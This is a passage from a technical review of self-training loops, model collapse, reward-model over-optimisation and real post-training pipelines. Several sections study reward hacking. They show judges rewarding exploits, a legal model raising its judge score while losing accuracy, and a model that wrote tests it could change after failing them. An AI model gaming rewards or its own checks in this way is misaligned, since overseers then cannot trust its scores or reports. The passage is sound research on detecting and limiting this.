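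Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, observed a change of this kind. In each of ten rounds, they fine-tuned fresh copies of LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on texts written by the previous round's model. In the unfiltered LLaMA loop, the share of regular forms in a set of English verbs rose from 62 to 87 per cent. Rare irregular forms disappeared first, and "wringed" had replaced "wrung" by round 3. In another version, a larger model scored the texts on how well they conveyed information, and only the best 70 per cent were kept. The share of regular forms still rose, but only to 71 per cent.

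They also measured how consistently similar meanings took similar grammatical forms. This score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 without a filter and to 0.33 when the loop kept a random 70 per cent, but rose to 0.48 with the quality filter. The increase therefore came from what the filter selected, not from the smaller sample.

Ren and colleagues tested a filter that opposed a language model's bias. The model invented acronyms in each round after seeing examples from earlier rounds, and it favoured acronyms that were common words. Without a filter, common words made up between 44 and 98 per cent of the final output, depending on the starting examples. When the filter passed on only uncommon acronyms, the share was between 22 and 50 per cent. The model still reintroduced common words in every round.

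They also trained Llama-2-7B for several rounds on preferences from a judge that rated helpfulness, and its answers became much longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while keeping the answers helpful, but a stronger instruction made them less helpful. The experiment doesn't show whether the learner's bias or the judge's caused the growth, because the judge may also have preferred long answers.

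### The exact limit for diffusion models

For diffusion models, one part of the learner's bias is simple enough to calculate, namely the trace of Gaussian noise that remains because they stop denoising early. Khelifa and colleagues derived the exact distribution to which an unfiltered loop converges when this is the only error. If a share $s$ of each training set is synthetic and the rest is fresh real data, the limit is

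$$p_* = (1-s)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} s^k\,\mathcal{U}_{(k+1)t_0}(p_{\text{data}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the point at which denoising stops, and $\mathcal{U}_t$ shrinks the data slightly towards zero and adds noise, with both effects growing with $t$. Each term represents data that have been through the model $k+1$ times. Each further round multiplies the distance to the limit by at most $\sqrt{s}\,e^{-t_0/2}$.

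Fine structure suffers most. Khelifa and colleagues split the distribution into components of increasing degree, where low degrees describe features such as the mean and spread, and high degrees describe finer details such as separate peaks. The limit keeps a fraction

$$\frac{(1-s)\,e^{-nt_0/2}}{1-s\,e^{-nt_0/2}}$$

of a component of degree $n$. With $s = 0.9$ and $t_0 = 0.01$, one pass through the model keeps 99 per cent of a component of degree 2 and 90 per cent of one of degree 20. The limit keeps 91 and 49 per cent.

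As the share of fresh data approaches zero, the limit approaches pure Gaussian noise, whatever the real images look like. The end point then depends only on how the model generates images, much as a chain of Bayesian learners ends at its prior. The noise stops compounding in the long run if developers shrink $t_0$ to zero over the rounds. A curator could reject the noisiest images, but every candidate would already contain noise from at least one pass.

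### Random draws that repeat

The software that samples a model's outputs can cause a much faster loss of variety. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained eight base language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, each on its own output. In each round, a model continued 4,200 Wikipedia passages, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on those.

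They generated the text with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose each token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and picks the token with the highest result. A token with an unusually small number is therefore likely to be chosen. A seed fixes these numbers so that a run can be repeated. But if a developer gives one seed to a whole batch, every continuation uses the same numbers at the same step, and reusing the seed in the next round repeats them.

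Suppose a word's random number is 0.02, where the average is 1. The formula in Liu and Han implies that the word is chosen about 68 per cent of the time in contexts where its probability is 5 per cent. If retraining closes half the gap between those two percentages, its probability rises to 37 per cent, and with the same random number it is then chosen 97 per cent of the time. With a new random number, it would be chosen 37 per cent of the time on average.

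They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. They ran the two StableLM models under all four combinations of shared and repeated draws.

| Same draws for the whole batch? | Same draws every round? | StableLM-2-1.6B after 3 rounds | StableLM-3B after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| No | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |

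*(All runs started at 0.98 or above.)*

Variety fell quickly only when the draws were both shared and repeated. Under those conditions, it dropped to between 0.045 and 0.38 within three rounds in seven of the eight models, even though a filter discarded half the text each time. With independent draws, it stayed at 0.98 or above in all seven. Some of the damage also remained in the models' weights. When the third-round StableLM-2-1.6B model generated text with independent draws, variety recovered to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every earlier sample still appeared in 46 per cent of the new ones.

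Even with independent draws, five models still drifted slowly, which is consistent with the gradual build-up of error in the theory. The other three became incoherent within three rounds, although their text still scored as varied because each piece of nonsense was different. Most conditions had only one run. The fast loss didn't appear at a lower sampling temperature of 0.7.

These results cast doubt on using the speed of collapse in earlier experiments as evidence about self-training itself. Liu and Han found the shared-seed pattern in the code that Kazdan and colleagues used with Gemma-2-27B. In the data released for one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. This doesn't show how much the duplication affected that study's conclusions, and Liu and Han didn't check which other reports of fast collapse had the same fault. Some sampling software avoids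 the problem by keeping the draws in a batch independent.

The same fault could make curation ineffective. If a developer sent the same prompt many times with one seed, every candidate would be identical, and the curator would have nothing to choose between. Giving each request its own seed prevents this.

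## How far the end point lies from what people wanted

Most of the results so far measure success by the curator's reward $r$, but people care about the true value $u$. A loop that raises $r$ in every round may raise $u$ at first and then lower it, and the curator's scores don't show the change.

### When selection raises true value

One large-pool round multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{r(x)}/\mathbb{E}[e^r]$. The new mean of $u$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[u\,e^r]/\mathbb{E}[e^r]$. Since the covariance of $u$ and $e^r$ is $\mathbb{E}[u\,e^r]-\mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[e^r]$, this gives

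$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[u] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[u] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(u,\,e^r)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}$$

True value $u$ rises only if it correlates positively with $e^r$ among the outputs the model currently produces. For smaller pools, the change in true value is the covariance of $u$ with the curation weight $H$. As with corrupted choices, this covariance can change sign during the loop.

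Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. A plain answer has a true value of 1 and a reward of 1, and a good answer has 3 for both. The third kind has a true value of 0 but gets a reward of 4 because it exploits a weakness in the judge. Real reward models have such weaknesses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, describes one that learned to score responses containing apologies highly.

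| Round | Plain | Good | Exploit | Mean reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 12% | 84% | 5% | 2.82 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 2% | 86% | 13% | 3.10 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 0% | 71% | 29% | 3.29 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0% | 47% | 53% | 3.53 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 0% | 11% | 89% | 3.89 | 0.32 |

*(Very large pools; rounded.)*

At the start, nearly all the variation is between plain and good answers, which the judge ranks correctly. Once the plain answers are mostly gone, selection is between good answers and exploits, and the judge ranks the exploits higher. The covariance is already slightly negative after one round. The judge doesn't change, and the average score it gives rises throughout.

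*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a similar quantity while training a legal reasoning model by reinforcement learning. The judge's score rose during training, but over about 15,000 scored answers its correlation with the true result stayed near zero and was often negative. At three early checkpoints, the model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50, 44 and 33 per cent. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training.

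### Worst-case error and average error

There is a simple guarantee if the judge is never far wrong. Suppose $r$ and $u$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every output that the initial model can produce. Let $x$ be an output that survives in the limit of a purely synthetic loop, and let $x'$ be the output with the highest true value. The surviving output has the highest reward, so

$$u(x) \;\ge\; r(x)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; r(x')-\varepsilon \;\ge\; u(x')-2\varepsilon$$

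The limit's true value is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of the best possible output. If a judge marks answers out of ten and is never wrong by more than half a mark, the loop ends within one mark of the best. The bound can't be improved in general, because a judge that overrates one answer by $\varepsilon$ and underrates another by $\varepsilon$ can reverse a true difference of almost $2\varepsilon$.

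The $2\varepsilon$ bound limits how much value is lost, but it doesn't determine which outputs survive. Zhao and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small error can replace every surviving output in a purely synthetic loop, though the bound means the replacements are almost as good.

Large errors in a judge's scores can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that scores every output too high by the same amount, which does not change which outputs are selected. Errors matter if they favour particular outputs.

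Benchmarks for judges usually measure something closer to average error, such as how often the judge picks the better of two answers. In the three-answer example, the judge's average error at the start is 0.04, because it is wrong only about exploits, which make up about 1 per cent of answers. If a tester drew pairs of different kinds of answer from the initial model, the judge would rank 96 per cent of them correctly. But its largest error is 4, so the $2\varepsilon$ bound allows a loss of 8, and the bound is useless because true values range only from 0 to 3.

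The average error is measured on the initial model's outputs, but selection shifts probability toward outputs the judge overrates. With a pool of $K$, one round can multiply an output's probability by at most $K$, so $t$ rounds can multiply the average error by at most $K^t$. For pairs ($K = 2$), this limit is 8 after three rounds and about 1,000 after ten. A low initial average therefore keeps the error low for a few rounds if pools are small, but may not over many rounds. In the large-pool example, the average error grows from 0.04 to 3.57 in six rounds.

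### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true value rises and then falls as a model is selected or trained for a higher score. Human labels were too expensive for this, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

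They used two methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the small judge's score kept rising, a pattern known as over-optimisation. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

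where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method and depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The formulas also show how far $d$ can go past its best value before the whole gain in gold score is lost. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that value. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at 2.7 times the value of $d$ at the peak.

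A large-pool curation loop moves along a similar path. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL divergence after $t$ rounds is $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so $d$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the fitted curves applied to such a loop, running it for two or three times the best number of rounds would erase all the gains.

Larger judges and more labels gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Judges of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. There was also weak evidence that judges with equal error on held-out comparisons were about equally robust, whatever their size. Average error therefore gives some indication of robustness in practice, though it doesn't guarantee it.

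Newer experiments show the same rise and fall with other kinds of judge. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge scored answers against lists of criteria. On a set of medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern also appears with DPO, which has no separate reward model.

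### Which errors do the damage

Random error alone doesn't explain the fall in true value. Suppose the reward is the true value $u$ plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. By the covariance formula, each large-pool round then raises the mean true value by the variance of $u$, and the mean reward by that amount plus the variance of the error. These gains are the same every round, so the mean true value never falls, although only half of the apparent improvement is real if the two variances are equal.

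Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the judge learns to reward length. Selection then produces answers much longer than any in that data, at lengths where extra words no longer help.

The shape of the error distribution also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that if a judge's scores are heavy-tailed, some model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original model. If the true value of the original model's outputs is light-tailed, the new model's outputs are on average almost no better in true value.

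Suppose the original model scores above 10,000 on one answer in $10^{12}$. A new model does so on one answer in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats because 99.9 per cent of its behaviour is unchanged. A KL penalty can therefore fail to prevent a large, meaningless gain in reward.

The large-pool formula does not apply to a heavy-tailed reward because the average of $e^r$ is infinite. Selection still works with finite pools, and the curation weight cannot exceed $K$. So with pools of four, an answer that starts with a probability of one in $10^{12}$ needs at least 20 rounds to become common.

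Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in reward model scores. They tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and most of the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for texts that would get extreme scores from the larger model. A language model that produced the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out more extreme cases.

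Light-tailed errors protect true value only if they are also independent of it, and Kwa and colleagues think a lack of independence explains the decline Gao and colleagues observed. They describe a judge that is correct on average at every level of true value but makes large errors only on outputs within one standard deviation of the mean. Strong selection by this judge can lead the loop to mediocre answers even though the judge is unbiased, because its largest overestimates of those outputs exceed the scores of much better outputs, which it assesses exactly.

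*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared verifiers with different flaws in a task where a program could calculate the true reward. Training on the exact reward for 150 steps raised the score on new problems from 0.73 to an average of 0.87 in two runs. Training instead on one flawed verifier lowered the true score to 0.67, although the verifier's score was 0.94 at the end. A verifier with another type of flaw did no harm.

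### How much selection a judge can support

A developer needs to know how far to optimise before true value falls, and the answer depends on how much the judge has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the number of comparisons. Let $M$ be that number, $D$ the permitted KL divergence from the original model, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true value, and $a$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If true values are independent and follow a bell curve, the average gain in true value is at most

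$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\log(1+2aM)\}}$$

The part with $D$ comes from a limit on the mean of a normal variable, which can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ when its distribution moves by $D$ nats. The part with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about which of the others are good. The best of $N$ independent normal values is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, so going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40 per cent.

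They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For every judge, they found the strength of selection that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest judge and noiseless labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this best strength, compared with 57 per cent for $M$ itself. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than that for the square root. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-$n$ with the exponential tilt of large-pool curation.

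The KL divergence recommended by the theory is about $\log(aM)$. If every comparison is relevant and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1, 100,000 comparisons allow a divergence of about 11.5 nats, which a large-pool loop reaches after about five rounds. Ten times as many comparisons would allow only about half a round more. If the judge's preferences were milder, the loop could run for more rounds, but each would change less. Real judges generalise from one response to similar ones, which this model represents only through $a$.

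### Retraining the judge

These limits apply to a judge that stays fixed. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new human comparisons of the current model's answers each round and retrain the judge on them. The judge then learns about the kinds of answers the model now gives, including any exploits.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that retraining raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$ if $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the total distance $d$ and the fitted coefficients stay the same. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. Retraining reduces the decline caused by unfamiliar outputs but, in this formula, does not reduce the constant share of the apparent gain that comes from random error.

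Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of people, labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the model they trained had 410 million. Most configurations had eight independent runs.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, models that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. Training the judge on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

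The model used to start each round also mattered a great deal. Going back to the original fine-tuned model and training it again with the improved judge was the most reliable choice. Runs that continued from the latest model didn't recover from their early over-optimisation, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the judge was being trained on new labels. Averaging the weights of older and newer models gave steady progress on average but did not fix the worst runs.

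A self-consuming loop resembles the version that continues from the latest model, because each round starts with what earlier rounds selected. Better judgement in round four can't restore good answers that the model no longer produces. A developer who keeps the original model and the accumulated labels can still start again.

Retraining may also make the errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse the model and the judge as one system. The model's answers determine the judge's next training data, so they change the rewards that later answers get. Standard training ignores this effect by treating the judge as fixed within each round. The model therefore moves towards answers the judge currently overrates, and the feedback on those answers can reinforce the same errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment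 collapse.

In their tests with small networks, it was particularly likely when the judge was too simple to represent the true value. For example, a judge might score answers only by a fixed number of points per word. If the ideal length is 300 words, no amount of data will make this judge score 300-word answers highest. Training it on labels for answers that are too short makes it reward length, training it on labels for answers that are too long makes it penalize length, and a mixture produces a compromise that is wrong for both.

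Their remedy penalizes the model during training for the effect its answers will have on the judge. They report that this prevented alignment collapse in simulations and, with the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, gave better-aligned responses than standard iterated RLHF.

### Three gaps between the judge and people's wishes

The experiments with gold models measure the gap between a judge and the preferences people state when they compare answers. More labels, larger judges and retraining can all narrow this gap. But the gold model defines what counts as good, so these experiments can't show whether the stated preferences were the right target.

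People's stated preferences can also differ from what they intended. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The evaluators wanted it to hold the ball, but they rewarded what they could see. More labels from the same people would make the judge better at predicting this mistake. The loop would then converge to their mistaken judgement, as a filtered regression converges to a biased verifier's estimate. The problem gets harder if people's preferences shift towards the model's output, because later labels no longer record what they wanted at the start.

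The people who state their preferences may differ from the people the model serves. Ferbach and colleagues point out that, according to the documentation of the ratings behind the LAION-Aesthetics datasets, the raters were not a diverse group and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A reward model could predict these raters' choices perfectly and still predict other people's poorly.

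Even if a judge scored each output as people intended, the single best output would lack the variety they wanted. Suppose 60 per cent of an image service's users like only style A and 40 per cent like only style B. A reward model fitted to their pairwise choices scores A higher than B by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If the image model starts by producing both styles equally often, 98 per cent of its pictures will be in style A after ten rounds of selection from large pools.

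This raises the average value of a single picture, because a random user likes A more often than B. But the service shows four pictures at a time and lets the user choose. If every picture is A, only 60 per cent of users see something they like. That share rises to 93 per cent if each picture is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The judge rates each picture separately, so its score can't reflect the benefit of a varied set.

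The $2\varepsilon$ bound doesn't cover this loss either, because even with $\varepsilon = 0$ the loop keeps only the highest-rated outputs.

### When drift stays small and when it compounds

Drift is the growing gap between what a loop produces and what people originally wanted. A short loop with a careful curator probably drifts little, because exploits that are rare at the start need several rounds to become common, and the early rounds mostly remove plainly bad answers. In the three-answer example, stopping after one round gives two thirds of the greatest possible improvement in true value.

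If the judge's average error starts low, reference data can keep the loss of true value small however long the loop runs. When $s < 1/K$, each output's frequency can rise to at most a fixed multiple of its frequency in the reference data, and the judge's average error can't grow by more than that factor. For pools of four and a synthetic share of 20 per cent, the factor is 4. Because average reward also never falls below its reference level, average true value can then fall by at most five times the initial average error, which is 0.2 in the example.

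With very large pools, the outcome depends on how much reference data the developer adds. If 20 per cent of the data is synthetic, the example's mean true value settles at 2.06, slightly above the initial 1.97, and exploits make up 4 per cent of the answers. If 50 per cent is synthetic, the mean settles at 1.42 and exploits make up 35 per cent. Reference data always dilutes the exploits, but it can't guarantee a net benefit if selection strongly favours them.

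Rare exploits may also disappear by chance, because sampling can lose rare bad outputs as well as rare good ones. This offers some protection, at least until the model's own generalisation makes an exploit more common.

If the exploit does keep appearing, a long run of good results provides little reassurance. Suppose that in the three-answer example the exploit starts at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, and that plain and good answers each make up about half of the rest. With unlimited samples, the mean true value is above 2.99 in round 5 and still 2.87 in round 10, but it falls to 0.88 by round 14. Each round multiplies the odds of the exploit over the good answer by the same factor of 2.7, but the exploit is too rare to affect the average much until about round 10.

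## Comparison with real post-training pipelines

Post-training is the training a language model gets after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Most developers now post-train partly on text that a model wrote and a judge or test approved, so the selection formulas describe a real step in their work. The long-run limits apply less well, because developers run few rounds of filtering, change the judge and the prompts along the way, and pretrain a new base model for each major generation. But a few rounds of strong selection can produce much of what the limits predict.

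### Filter-and-fine-tune methods

The theory fits best where developers filter a model's answers and fine-tune on those that remain. Amin and colleagues describe three such methods. STaR is a loop with a verifier, in which developers prompt the model for step-by-step solutions, discard those with wrong answers, fine-tune the original model on the rest, and repeat. ReST filters with a reward model based on human preferences and also adds human-written data, which makes it a mixed loop with reference data. ReST-EM leaves out the human data and starts fine-tuning from the base model in each round, so it is close to a purely synthetic loop.

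Developers of chat models call this kind of procedure rejection sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the steps: choose prompts and a reward model, generate several answers to each prompt, keep the top-ranked ones, and fine-tune the starting model on them. Meta used this method alone for the early RLHF versions of its 2023 chat model, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Only the largest model generated candidate answers, and the smaller models were trained on the top-ranked ones.

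Rejection sampling usually selects more strongly than the theory's noisy curator, because it always takes the top-scoring candidate. With ten candidates, 65 per cent of winners come from the top tenth of the model's outputs and only one in a thousand from the bottom half. Selection also compounds over repeated rounds. If the model learns the distribution of selected outputs perfectly each time, $t$ rounds of choosing the best of $K$ are equivalent to choosing the best of $K^t$ outputs from the original model, so two rounds with ten candidates match one round with a hundred.

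Tiny score differences therefore matter much sooner under strict best-of-n selection than under noisy curation. If one of two equally common answers always scores 0.01 higher, a noisy curator barely shifts their odds in one round, but strict best-of-ten selection cuts the lower-scoring answer to 0.1 per cent of the selection. A small average difference between whole styles of answer has less effect, because scores also vary within each style.

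### Documented recipes

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) documents six rounds of post-training with rejection sampling. In each round, a recent version of the model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and a reward model picked the best. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected answers and other data, then applied DPO. Annotators compared new answers in every round and sometimes edited the better one. In the idealised theory, six rounds with pools of 10 would be equivalent to one selection from a million answers. Meta's loop must have selected far less strongly, because real models only partly learn to reproduce the selected answers and much of the data came from elsewhere.

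*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a single round of filtering between two stages of reinforcement learning. After the first stage, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek checked some answers with fixed rules and used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare others with a reference answer. It then added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks to the roughly 600,000 filtered ones, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.

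More recent recipes rely more on reinforcement learning. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks a standard stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family trained with one pass each of fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed most of that recipe, puts the fine-tuning set at 2.1 million examples. For general chat, Nvidia trained the model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) against a judge built on another developer's model. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), then merged them into one.

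| Model | Rounds | Candidates per prompt | Judge or check | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 6 | Typically 10–30 | Reward model, Llama-based scores, code execution | New comparisons every round |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 1 of filtering, 2 stages of reinforcement learning | "Multiple" when filtering, 16 in reinforcement learning | Rules, DeepSeek-V3, reward models | Annotators checked examples |
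| Olmo 3 (2025) | 1 pass through three stages | Pairs in DPO | GPT-4.1, a preference heuristic, checkable answers | Countable, since the data are public |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026) | Successive stages of reinforcement learning | Several, with every pair compared | Judge built on Qwen3-235B | Human comparisons in the judge's training |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Specialist training, then one merger | Close to earlier DeepSeek settings | Rules and tests, or the model itself | A "minimal set" of annotations, no number |

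Developers disclose these details unevenly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the choice of prompts and reward model and the order of steps are poorly documented. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek gives an overall share of human-written data, but Meta reports that human annotations made up 2.4 per cent of Llama 3's multilingual fine-tuning data and rejection-sampled answers 18.8 per cent.

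The number of rounds developers use may have little to do with how many would work best. The newsletter Interconnects counts five preference rounds for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for an earlier Nemotron model. It suggests that the reasons for using several rounds are mainly practical, since annotation companies deliver data in batches and small training runs let developers catch problems early.

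### Starting points, judges and prompts

The theory's perfect learner copies its training data regardless of its starting weights. Fine-tuning for both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 restarted from pretrained weights, but the new training data came from later models, so the loop continued through the data. With an imperfect learner, restarting brings back some of the base model's behavior and some outputs that the loop had lost.

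Fresh pretraining departs further from the self-consuming loop. The largest DeepSeek-V4 base model scored 55.2 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 28.3 per cent for the previous base model. Both are base models, so post-training did not contribute to this gain. Song and colleagues found that filtering a model's own answers adds little factual knowledge, so a self-selection loop could hardly have produced the improvement.

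The judge rarely stays fixed either. In each round, Meta trained its reward model on all the comparisons available by then, as in iterated RLHF. DeepSeek-V4 has no separate reward model for tasks that are hard to check. The model grades its own answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust. Theorems that assume a fixed reward don't cover this design, and a judge that changes with the model can become more lenient, as happened in *Soft-SVeRL*.

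Nvidia trains a separate generative judge to reproduce human rankings and helpfulness scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes this training, argues that such judges generalise better than ordinary reward models. The training recipe for Nemotron-Cascade 2 also rewards concise answers, to stop responses from growing longer.

Prompts change too. Meta made its prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved. Olmo 3's developers discarded reinforcement learning prompts that the model already answered correctly too often, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

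Filtering also changes the mix of prompts, which single-prompt formulas leave out. If a developer samples 16 answers per question and keeps all the correct ones, a question with a 90 per cent success rate supplies about 14 examples and one with a 10 per cent rate supplies one or two. Meta had a similar problem when it kept only code-related answers with perfect marks from a Llama judge. Performance fell at first, mainly because the filter had removed too many hard prompts. Meta restored the balance by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

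### New information

In a purely synthetic loop, the curator's choices are the only outside information. Real pipelines add human comparisons, new prompts, program tests and answers from other models. Meta's experience with code suggests that outside information matters a lot. Its two smaller Llama 3 models improved greatly when trained on data from a larger model, but the largest model gained nothing from training on its own unfiltered data and sometimes got worse.

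Meta then had the model write solutions and tests, run them, and revise whatever failed. Only dialogues that passed every check went into the training set. About 20 per cent of solutions were wrong at first but corrected after feedback. This fits the prediction that a loop needs outside information to improve, although Meta doesn't give figures for the comparison. Because the model wrote the tests and could change them after a failure, the check was not fully independent.

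Specialists can supply information that a model's own answers lack. In the Nemotron 3.5 Super experiments, Nvidia's model was trained by reinforcement learning on one set of expert-built tasks at a time. Training on the software tasks raised its score on SWE-bench Pro V2, which tests programming on real projects, from 86.9 to 92.1 per cent.

### Training that doesn't copy the winners

Unlike fine-tuning on winners, reinforcement learning also uses the rejected answers. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive values and lowers that of the others. If all 16 answers are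 right or all are wrong, the rewards provide no training signal.

A small GRPO update has a similar average effect to curation. For a single question, the first small step of GRPO points, on average, in the same direction as the first small step of fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. This is because subtracting the average reward over the model's own samples doesn't change the expected direction of the update. Negative feedback mainly makes the step less noisy. The two methods diverge later, because fine-tuning keeps copying the same correct answers while reinforcement learning soon samples new ones from the updated model.

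Reinforcement learning resembles a long series of very small retraining rounds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 updates and sampled fresh answers about every 16 updates, for roughly 650 cycles. The run passed through its questions only 1.6 times, so almost everything the model learned about a given question came from training on other questions. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

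DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 updates, so the usual KL penalty didn't tie this model to its starting point. The optimum of each stage is the reference distribution multiplied by an exponential function of the reward. If all 26 stages had reached their optimum, these factors would have multiplied together, giving the same result as one stage with a penalty 26 times weaker. When the reference moves, the penalty limits how fast a model changes more than how far it can move from its starting point.

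DPO differs more from curation, because it can favour the better of two answers while making both less probable. In a curation loop with a perfect learner, the top-scoring output never loses probability. Meta added a term to Llama 3's DPO training partly to stop preferred answers from losing probability.

The answers in DPO don't have to come from the model being trained either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs for which GPT-4.1 chose the winning and losing models from a pool of 23. Such data can teach a model answers it would almost never have produced, so the limit set by its initial outputs no longer applies.

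The merger in DeepSeek-V4 uses distillation. More than ten specialists act as teachers, and the student learns from the probabilities they assign to text that it has written itself. Training minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences from the student $p$ to the teachers $p_i$. If the weights $w_i$ sum to one, the ideal student is

$$p(x) \propto \prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

Combining teachers in this way multiplies their preferences, as sequential curators do, and favours compromises. Suppose one teacher gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 90, 1 and 9 per cent, and another gives them 1, 90 and 9 per cent. With equal weights, the student produces C 32 per cent of the time, although each teacher produces it only 9 per cent of the time. DeepSeek intends the student to follow the mathematics teacher on mathematics and the coding teacher on code, which should make such conflicts less common.

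### Similar answers from different models

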